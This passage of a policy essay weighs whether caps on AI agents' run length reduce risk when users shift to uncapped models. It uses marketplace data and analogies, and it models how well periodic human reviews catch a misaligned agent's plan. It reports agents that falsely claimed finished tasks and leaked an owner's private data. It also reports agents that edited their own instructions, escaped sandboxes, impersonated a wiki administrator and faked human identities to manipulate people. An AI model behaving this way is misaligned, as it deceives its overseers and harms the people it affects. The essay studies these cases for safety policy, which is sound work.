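x(λ·r_u − r_c)

The cap reduces risk only if this number is negative, which requires

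λ < r_c / r_u

Suppose a cap stops 100 hours of runs, and an hour outside the cap is twice as risky as an hour inside it (r_c = 1, r_u = 2). If 30 per cent of the hours leak, risk changes by 100 × (0.6 − 1) = −40 units, from an original 100. If 60 per cent leak, it changes by 100 × (1.2 − 1) = +20 units, and people would have been safer without the cap. The break-even leakage rate is 50 per cent.

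The table gives the change in risk for 100 stopped hours under other assumptions.

| Risk of an uncapped hour | Break-even leakage | 30% leaks | 60% leaks | 90% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of a capped hour | None | −85 | −70 | −55 |
| The same | 100% | −70 | −40 | −10 |
| Twice as high | 50% | −40 | +20 | +80 |
| Five times as high | 20% | +50 | +200 | +350 |

An hour of running an uncapped model could be riskier than an hour of running a capped one because fewer people can notice trouble and step in. Weaker models also make more mistakes, and some small ones are easier to trick.

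But a weaker model can also do less damage. Kimi K3, for example, was far behind the best closed models at developing exploits. So r_u may be higher than r_c for deleted files and mistaken payments, but lower for harm that takes great skill. A cap could then make ordinary accidents more common and a catastrophe less likely.

The formula treats the hours that don't leak as harmless, although many would go ahead after a person had reviewed the work. A slower system may also need more hours for the same job. If ten hours on Claude become 25 on an old server, λ can exceed 100 per cent.

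Customers who leave may also take their short runs with them. In the example with 30 per cent leakage, if they also move 40 hours of work that the cap would have allowed, this adds 40 × (2 − 1) = 40 units of risk and cancels the whole benefit. To avoid this, a provider would have to set the cap loose enough that few customers left altogether.

### What people use on OpenRouter

Nobody has imposed a safety cap on run length and measured how users responded. The closest evidence on AI comes from the marketplace OpenRouter, because its customers can switch models easily and it publishes how many tokens each model processes.

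*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives the most detailed first-hand account. Chinese open-weight models processed as little as 1.2 per cent of a week's tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Over the year they averaged 13 per cent, compared with 13.7 per cent for open-weight models from elsewhere and about 70 per cent for closed models from outside China.

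The shift continued in 2026. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which analysed the marketplace's weekly figures, found that Chinese developers' share rose from 15 to 52 per cent in the year to mid-April. The investor Tunguz put the share of open-weight models from all countries at 69.1 per cent around mid-year. In the week to 22 November, the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine processed 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

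These figures are a poor measure of how much long runs move to uncapped models. Yicai Global points out that they leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and models that companies run on their own premises, so they miss the self-hosted runs that worry critics most. Not all Chinese models are open-weight, and token counts do not measure the length of a run because they also depend on how much history the scaffold resends.

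A model's share of traffic can also change without anyone switching. The marketplace's traffic grew 29-fold in a year, from 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of November 2025. If most of the newcomers started with cheap Chinese models, those models would have gained share even if every existing customer kept using the same models.

### The weeks around 4 April

When Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions, many people had a reason to look for another model. Analysts cited in Li's *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (2026) attributed about 20 per cent of token consumption to OpenClaw at its peak. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026), many people running agents were choosing Chinese models, which by OpenRouter's estimates could cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones.

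If the cut-off had pushed many people towards these models, use of the models should have jumped after 4 April. The table shows weekly tokens on OpenRouter, in trillions. The first week's figures come from Li, the second week's from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, and the last week's from Coinlive. Coinlive's percentage changes also imply the third week's figures.

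| Week in 2026 | All models | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–29 March | 22.7 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| 30 March–5 April | 27.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 6–12 April | Not given | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 13–19 April | 20.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

Instead, use of the leading Chinese models fell by two-thirds in two weeks, while use of the American ones rose by 62 per cent. Use of Chinese models had risen by about a third in each of the two weeks up to 5 April, but the new rule applied only on the last two days of that period.

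This doesn't show that OpenClaw users stayed with Claude. Subscribers had been sending requests straight to Anthropic, so OpenRouter's figures didn't include their earlier use. A subscriber who kept Claude but began paying for it through OpenRouter would appear as new demand for an American model, while one who moved to an OpenAI subscription or to DeepSeek's own API wouldn't appear at all.

Other changes could explain the Chinese decline. Li reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud had raised their prices. In addition, the national totals cover only the marketplace's top nine models. Six of the nine were Chinese in late March and four in mid-April, so the later Chinese total covered two fewer models, even if people kept using those that dropped out. This change in coverage explains only part of the fall, because the fifth and sixth Chinese models together had processed less than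 2 trillion tokens in late March.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A sharper test came two months later, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* dates their launch to 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those it employed. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

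Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company says it reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could identify them too. It obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

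An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Officials had often done this for chips going to China, but never on this scale. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to an October analysis by Lawfare.

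Many observers expected customers to leave. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) quotes the analyst Neil Shah, who predicted that the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Another analyst, Paul Triolo, thought companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until Washington explained its criteria. Z.ai, which was releasing GLM-5.2, said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose more than 30 per cent in a day.

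OpenRouter's figures appear to support these predictions. *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026), an article in China's *National Business Daily*, compared the week of 22–28 June with the week before. Use of the leading Chinese models rose by 8.4 per cent, or about 1.6 trillion tokens, to 20.39 trillion, while use of the leading American models fell by 26.2 per cent, or about 1.5 trillion tokens, to 4.25 trillion. The two changes are similar in size, as they would be if customers had moved their work from the American models to the Chinese ones.

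Most of this match arises because the totals count only models on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had not withdrawn, dropped out of the ranking that week from ninth place, so all its tokens disappeared from the American total. GLM-5.2 entered in seventh place with 2.11 trillion tokens, more than the entire Chinese gain. It had processed about 1.27 trillion the week before without making the list, so Sonnet 4.6, which was on the list, must have processed at least that many in the same week. Its removal from the list therefore explains at least 84 per cent of the American loss.

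A short first week also inflates GLM-5.2's own growth figure of 66 per cent. By 宋's account the model came out on 17 June, so the figure compares a full week with about five days. Its average daily use grew by about 19 per cent, which is unremarkable for a new model.

The withdrawal would have been an imperfect test of a cap in any case. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few people could have built long-running agents around it, and those who had could go back to an older Claude model. A cap on every closed model would remove that fallback for long runs but leave all the models available for short ones. Fable 5 also cost $50 per million output tokens, against $3.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its first customers were probably those least tempted by a cheaper model.

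### Price, new releases and free offers

American companies had begun moving to Chinese models well before either event. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models took more than 30 per cent of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in every week from 8 February, compared with 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* found that Chinese models overtook American ones in March and reached 63 per cent in the first week of July, just after Anthropic restored Fable 5. Quartz gives a peak of 46 per cent, so the two counts must use different methods. Neither shows a rise that began with a restriction.

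The companies mostly talk about price. An analyst at OpenRouter told CNBC that open Chinese models were 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the top American ones. The start-up Lindy cut the cost of running its assistant by 90 per cent when it moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). A founder interviewed in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) compared the choice to buying a Honda instead of a Ferrari.

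A low price alone does not seem to be enough to attract users. Across the models on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. They compared different models at their usual prices and didn't follow customers after a price change, so the finding is weak evidence of what one company would do if its bill doubled.

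New releases can move a lot of work in days. Use of open-weight models jumped when DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out, and stayed higher afterwards. In September 2026, an anonymous developer put a model called Space Bunny Alpha on OpenRouter. 陈 (2026) reports in *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* that it ranked third by the following week, with almost 14 trillion tokens. Free offers have a similar effect. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, noted that a free preview model reached the top five within days of its launch in April.

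The figures also swing for no obvious reason. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed the most popular model's token use falling 28 per cent in a week. A cap would have to move a lot of work to uncapped models before its effect was visible in data this noisy.

OpenRouter could measure leakage much better with an experiment. It could apply a cap on closed models to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, then compare how much each half used open-weight models. The experiment would miss anyone who moved to their own hardware, but it would separate the effect of the cap from the effects of new releases and prices, which would be the same for both halves.

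### Which work would leak

Customers seem to move simple work more readily than difficult work. CodeSOTA estimates that Anthropic's models accounted for 12.3 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the four weeks to mid-April but 45.8 per cent of the spending. Fortune (2026) reported almost the same split in August. Customers who pay that much more presumably believe that cheaper models would not do the job as well.

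Some customers also stay with a model that suits them. About 40 per cent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among later starters. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that when a model is the first to solve a customer's problem, the customer builds software around it and has little reason to change. But a customer whose agent sorts receipts can switch it to another model in minutes.

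The leakage rate is an average over hours of work that carry different risks. Suppose a cap stops 80 hours of simple work and 20 hours of difficult work. Each simple hour carries a risk of 0.25 and each difficult hour a risk of 4, and these risks double on an uncapped model. If 70 per cent of the simple hours leak to uncapped models but only 10 per cent of the difficult ones do, the overall leakage rate is 58 per cent.

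| Work | Hours stopped | Risk removed | Hours that leak | Risk added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80 | 20 | 56 | 28 | +8 |
| Difficult | 20 | 80 | 2 | 16 | −64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 58 | 44 | −56 |

The cap cuts risk by more than half, but the break-even formula would predict a rise of 16 units if it were applied to the average, because 58 per cent is above the break-even point of 50. The formula would instead understate the risk if the riskiest work were the easiest to move, as it might be for someone planning a crime, who has a strong reason to avoid a provider that keeps records.

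### China's limits on gaming

Governments have more experience limiting how long people may do something, and China has tried it on a large scale with video games. From November 2019, game companies had to stop anyone under 18 from playing for more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and holidays only.

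*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested China's 2019 playtime rule with data from Unity, whose software many games are built on. The records covered 7 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion player profiles in China, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it. The researchers counted play as heavy if a profile was active for more than four hours a day on six days of the week.

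Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.88 per cent of profiles in an average week. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high as before, far below the doubling that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful change. Heavy play increased more over the same weeks in countries without such a rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden. The researchers also followed 10,000 profiles individually, including any that later appeared to be playing from abroad through a virtual private network, and again found no fall. They also found no fall after the government tightened the rule in 2021.

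The data do not include players' ages, which is a serious gap. Tencent, China's largest game company, said in 2020 that minors accounted for only 6.4 per cent of play on its games. If the same was true of Unity's games and every minor had halved their playing time, the total would have fallen by about 3 per cent. Average weekly play rose by 7 per cent, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours, so growth among adults could easily have outweighed a large fall among minors. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge this but still think the most likely explanation is that the policy didn't work.

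Wang's later study, *Restricting Video Games in China*, does have ages and suggests the opposite. It used a national household survey to compare students aged 16 and 17, whom the 2021 rule covered, with students aged 18 and 19, whom it did not. The minors' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the older group's. Their grades, study time and health did not measurably improve. The survey relies on students' own reports and includes fewer than a thousand students in this age range in each round, but the study compares the right groups.

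Both studies could be right. Unity's customers are mostly small developers, while the large companies had the staff to check identities and faced the most political pressure to do so. Minors may have played much less overall but somewhat more on small companies' games. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility but advise caution because the increase they found was so small.

Wang also reports survey evidence that about a third of minors got round the rule by using a parent's account. This figure counts people rather than hours, and some of them may have borrowed the account only occasionally, so it is not a leakage rate. If a third of the hours blocked by an autonomy cap moved to uncapped models, the cap would still reduce risk as long as an hour on an uncapped model was less than three times as dangerous as an hour on a capped one.

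### Truck drivers and their logs

American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Federal rules have limited their hours since the 1930s, and Levinson's *‘Data Driven’ Review* recounts how drivers, employers and customers have evaded them for just as long when it was profitable. From December 2017, drivers had to record their hours on an electronic device connected to the truck's engine. The Department of Transportation expected this to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

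Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the results. According to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, their data covered millions of driver inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They looked at carriers of different sizes before the requirement, during a first period of light enforcement, and after strict enforcement began.

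Drivers who had broken the hours limit for decades began to keep to it once they no longer controlled the record. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the most serious violations of the hours rules fell by about 36 per cent soon after the requirement took effect and by more than 50 per cent under strict enforcement.

Crashes did not fall, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they rose by 11.6 per cent for the smallest carriers and by 9 per cent for those with two to 20 trucks. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, especially among small and medium-sized carriers that had not used such devices before. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the researchers attribute this to drivers hurrying to cover more miles in the hours they had left. FreightWaves notes that drivers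 usually earn by the mile.

A critic quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputed the finding on speeding but not the results on crashes. The critic had seen speeding violations decrease, and credited the tracking systems that carriers often buy along with the logging devices. Managers can see a truck's speed on these systems, so drivers slow down.

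Hurried drivers add a term to the break-even formula. If h hours of work continue within the cap and the risk of each changes by d, the total change becomes

x(λ·r_u − r_c) + h·d

In the example with 30 per cent leakage, the cap saves 40 units. If 1,000 hours continue under the cap and each becomes 4 per cent riskier, they add 40 units, which cancels the benefit. People with capped agents could hurry too. They might run ten agents at once, pay for a faster version of the model, or let the agent act without asking so that it spends none of its four hours waiting. A cap that counts actions would remove some of these incentives, but it would encourage people to pack more into each action.

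### How far the comparison holds

Both limits changed behaviour most where an outside party tracked the time and knew whose time it was. AI agents vary widely in how fully they meet these conditions.

| | Minors' games, 2021 rule | Truck drivers | Agent in a provider's own product | Agent on its owner's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the clock | The game company | A device wired to the engine | The provider | The owner |
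| How the enforcer knows who is covered | Identity cards | Roadside inspections | A customer account | It usually doesn't |
| Easiest way round | A parent's account | Working faster within the limit | Another account, product or model | Changing a setting |

The availability of substitutes matters as much as the time limit. Wang reports that Chinese teenagers mostly kept playing the same popular team games because their friends played them, and cites a study that found no shift to offline games. A truck driver cannot easily find a truck without a logging device, but someone whose agent has reached its limit can point the scaffold at another model without needing anyone else to switch.

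Evasion also takes less of an agent owner's time. A teenager has to borrow a parent's account and then sit and play, and a driver who breaks the rules has to stay awake, but an agent's owner can set up the alternative once and leave it running every night. Leakage would therefore probably be higher among people who write their own scaffolds than the gaming evidence suggests. People who use a provider's ready-made product would first have to learn to install and run something else, and many of them would find it easier to check on the agent every four hours.

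## Which dangers remain when some people ignore a cap

A cap that many people ignore is still useful if those who obey it are the ones whose agents would have caused harm. That depends on whether the danger is an accident by a well-meaning owner, deliberate damage by a criminal, or a misaligned agent, which pursues aims its developers did not intend and could cause damage that nobody wanted.

### Accidents by well-meaning owners

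Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents around the clock in OpenClaw for *Agents of Chaos*, while twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Four of the agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run commands freely on its own virtual machine and send email and chat messages.

The researchers made four attempts to trap agents in a loop. In the first, they told an agent to watch its files until they stopped changing, and it finished after about three minutes. In the second, an agent had to write the time into a file and keep checking that the entry was recent. It started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete. The third attempt, a conversation between two agents, ended after six minutes. In the fourth, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with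 their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for.

A 24-hour cap would have interrupted that conversation on the first day, but it would have saved very little money. Even at $15 per million tokens, the hosted price for output from the newer and larger Kimi K3, 60,000 tokens cost 90 cents. The background scripts are harder to cap because they are ordinary programs that don't need the model. They would keep running after a cap had stopped the agent, until somebody noticed them.

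The more serious failures in the study took little time. One agent gave a stranger the text of its owner's emails, including a Social Security number and a bank account number, after the stranger claimed to have an urgent deadline. About ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed a mail server. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. An owner who reads only the agent's summary at each check could approve another four hours of work that builds on a mistake.

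The researchers got the idea for the loop experiment from a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one down, then learned that another user had been prompting them every few messages. If any person's message could reset a cap, those agents would have counted as supervised, even though their owner did not know what was happening.

Default settings matter most for accidents, because a well-meaning owner has little reason to change them. OpenClaw, for example, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, and its developers could just as easily make it stop after a day without human involvement. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Reluctance to make that effort probably also keeps people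 on default settings. The experiment also suggests that some owners will approve an agent's next stretch of work without looking at the last one.

How much a default cap achieves depends on who turns it off. Suppose 80 of 100 owners keep the cap, and it prevents half of their accidents. If every owner would otherwise have one accident a year, the total falls by 40 per cent, from 100 to 60. But if the 20 who turn it off are more reckless and have three accidents each, the total falls by only 29 per cent, from 140 to 100.

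In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, most by adding memory, scheduled wake-ups or tools to a general-purpose model. Six had no programming experience when they started. Many of their controls were only advisory. After one companion disclosed its owner's occupation in a forum post, they agreed informally that it would consult her, and it generally did. Another owner changed her companion's access to read-only after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. A third deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, because the companion had called it too controlling.

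The researchers conclude that owners tended to add enforced limits after something had gone wrong. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from the owner who switched to read-only access. All ten owners came from one social media platform, and nine described their companions as romantic partners. Still, people who are happy to let an agent write its own diary probably wouldn't add a strict timer before they had a reason to.

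The same study inspected the code of twelve open-source projects and found that similar-looking limits can work very differently. In an assistant called Sentient, the program holds back notifications during quiet hours. In another, GAIA, the prompt includes an instruction for the model to stop if a background job has started by mistake, but no code enforces this. A cap written as an instruction would have the same weakness. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could even edit their own instruction files.

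A default cap enforced by code would therefore help many owners who would never write one themselves. But it would stop stuck agents and forgotten jobs far more reliably than it would prevent leaked emails or damaged files. Read-only access would have protected those files however long the agent had been running. Feng and colleagues recommend that scaffolds offer it, along with confirmation of individual actions.

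### Attackers with cheap models

An autonomy cap relies on the person who steps in wanting to prevent harm. In a deliberate attack, that person is the attacker. To obey a four-hour cap while breaking into a hospital's network, the attacker would only have to check the agent's progress every four hours and tell it to continue.

Attackers also have easy ways to avoid a cap. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026 by three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are scaffolds originally built for authorised testing of an organisation's defences.

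A cap is hard to enforce whether an attacker runs an open-weight model privately or buys access through a reseller. An attacker who runs the model privately has no provider to enforce the cap. A reseller depends on a provider, but the provider sees the reseller's accounts, where one attacker's requests may be mixed with those of many other customers. Closing such an account would interrupt the attack only until the reseller opened another.

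According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the framework attracting most attention is Artex. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, and it was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

These attacks can also be quick. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described one on a healthcare organisation in Argentina (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attacker named the target and asked the agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. A four-hour cap would not have interrupted it. Loui added that when an older model refuses to help, attackers can start a new session and try again. Doing so would also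 reset any cap that counted each conversation separately.

The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them, but they were also noisy and so easy to detect.

This judgement covers only the attacks that the agency knows about, and it would be less likely to hear of quieter ones. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may prioritise stealth. Organisations also fail to prevent many attacks that they could, since many of these weaknesses have gone unrepaired for years. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, has said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

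A cap that only some people obey could make that imbalance worse. On 1 December the NCSC responded to news that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. Suppose a company's agent is repairing its servers when a four-hour cap pauses it at 10 p.m., and nobody is there to approve more work until 8 a.m. An attacker whose agent has no cap gains ten hours. Companies with staff on duty at night could avoid the delay, but small ones would need an exemption.

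### A misaligned agent in a long run

Osogami worried that a long sequence of harmless-looking actions could end in catastrophe. To cause harm on that scale against its owner's wishes, an agent would have to make a long plan, hide it from the people checking its work, and recover when parts of it failed. The most capable models are the most likely to manage this, and a few companies keep those models on their own servers.

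If that is right, the hobbyist with a private scaffold matters much less. A cap would have to bind only those few companies, and it could cover most of this danger for as long as their lead lasts. They could also enforce it. An agent that escaped from its sandbox would still need a reply from the company's servers for every further step, unless it had also stolen the model's weights. The company could stop the agent by refusing to reply. No outside company could do that to an agent running on a downloaded model.

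Recent incidents lend some support to this view. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major cases in which agents got out of their sandboxes and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. They imitated the administrator's account by replacing one letter of its name with an almost identical Cyrillic one. In another, during security tests by the AI Security Institute, agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. In September 2026 METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee about a case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which may be Moody's third (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

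Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human. The objection has some merit here, since the agents on the wiki were apparently trying to complete their assigned work. Their behaviour is better evidence that capable agents can get round restrictions than that they have secret aims.

One objection is that open-weight models currently catch up after about six months. Cheaper models are improving too, and *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about them. How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute ability or from its advantage over the defences around it. In hacking, the delay gives defenders time to repair flaws, but a human reviewer will be about as easy to deceive in six months as today unless a stronger model helps with the review.

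Companies' own use of their models is a more serious gap. The wiki incident involved OpenAI's own agents, and the fake identities appeared in a government evaluation, so a cap on customers' runs would probably have covered neither. Osogami's scheme requires a filing before deployment, but a company could argue that an agent it uses for internal research has not been deployed. Yet a cap would be easiest to apply here, because the company controls the scaffold, the model and the logs.

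Outsiders would have trouble checking whether a company complied with a cap. METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect later reviews to have different terms. An inspector enforcing a cap would need at least the activity logs and some assurance that no other agents were running unlogged.

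The wiki also shows how agents can get around a limit that applies to each of them individually. They shared their work through a page on someone else's website, where a counter inside one agent's scaffold would not register it. Osogami had no solution for such unplanned collaboration.

Harm may not need a long run at all. Suppose an agent must work for T hours to do serious damage, a person reviews its work every c hours, and each review has a chance q of exposing the plan. The number of reviews before the damage is n = ⌈T/c⌉ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the plan goes unnoticed with probability

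(1 − q)ⁿ

The table assumes that each review has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the plan.

| Work needed to do the damage | Unnoticed under a 4-hour cap | Unnoticed under a 24-hour cap |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 100% |
| 40 hours | 13% | 80% |

On these figures, a short cap protects well against slow plans but not at all against quick ones. If the agent ran 2.5 times as fast, the 40-hour plan would take 16 hours and would escape notice about half the time under the four-hour cap. A cap on the number of actions rather than on hours would avoid that problem. The formula also treats each review as an independent chance to catch the plan, but a false report that satisfied the owner at one review may well satisfy them at the next.

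Some long runs would escape the cap, and a single one might be enough for a catastrophe, but a partial cap can still reduce the risk. If each of 1,000 long runs has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent. A cap that leaves only 100 such runs lowers it to 10 per cent. If each run has a 5 per cent chance, however, 100 runs still make a catastrophe almost certain. A partial cap therefore helps most while the models are only slightly dangerous, and much less once an ordinary long run carries a serious risk.

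### Capping only the careful

If a country adopts a cap and only careful people obey it, critics can say this is the worst way to divide the burden. Careful owners already check their agents, so they gain little safety and lose hours of useful work. The attackers the NCSC describes carry on as before, while some of the companies defending against them must wait for approval. Some other long runs move to systems where an hour of work is riskier.

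In a country without a cap, scaffolds could still restrict what agents can access, and organisations could still repair known flaws. The experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security methods and policy choices can largely control the risks from language models. Many of these measures work regardless of who runs the agent or how long it has been running.

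Defenders of a cap would answer that many people are careful when their software makes it easy, and that a default timer would protect them from their own neglect. More importantly, the careful group might include the companies with the most capable models. Ordinary security practice is much better at keeping strangers out than at noticing when a company's own agent starts using the access it was given to work towards something else. An interruption every few hours gives people a chance to notice this, even if criminals ignore the cap.

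The second case is stronger if the rule covers how those companies use their own agents. If it exempts that use, a mandatory cap loses most of its value against the gravest danger, while the companies' customers bear the delays. Good defaults without a legal cap would then probably be better.
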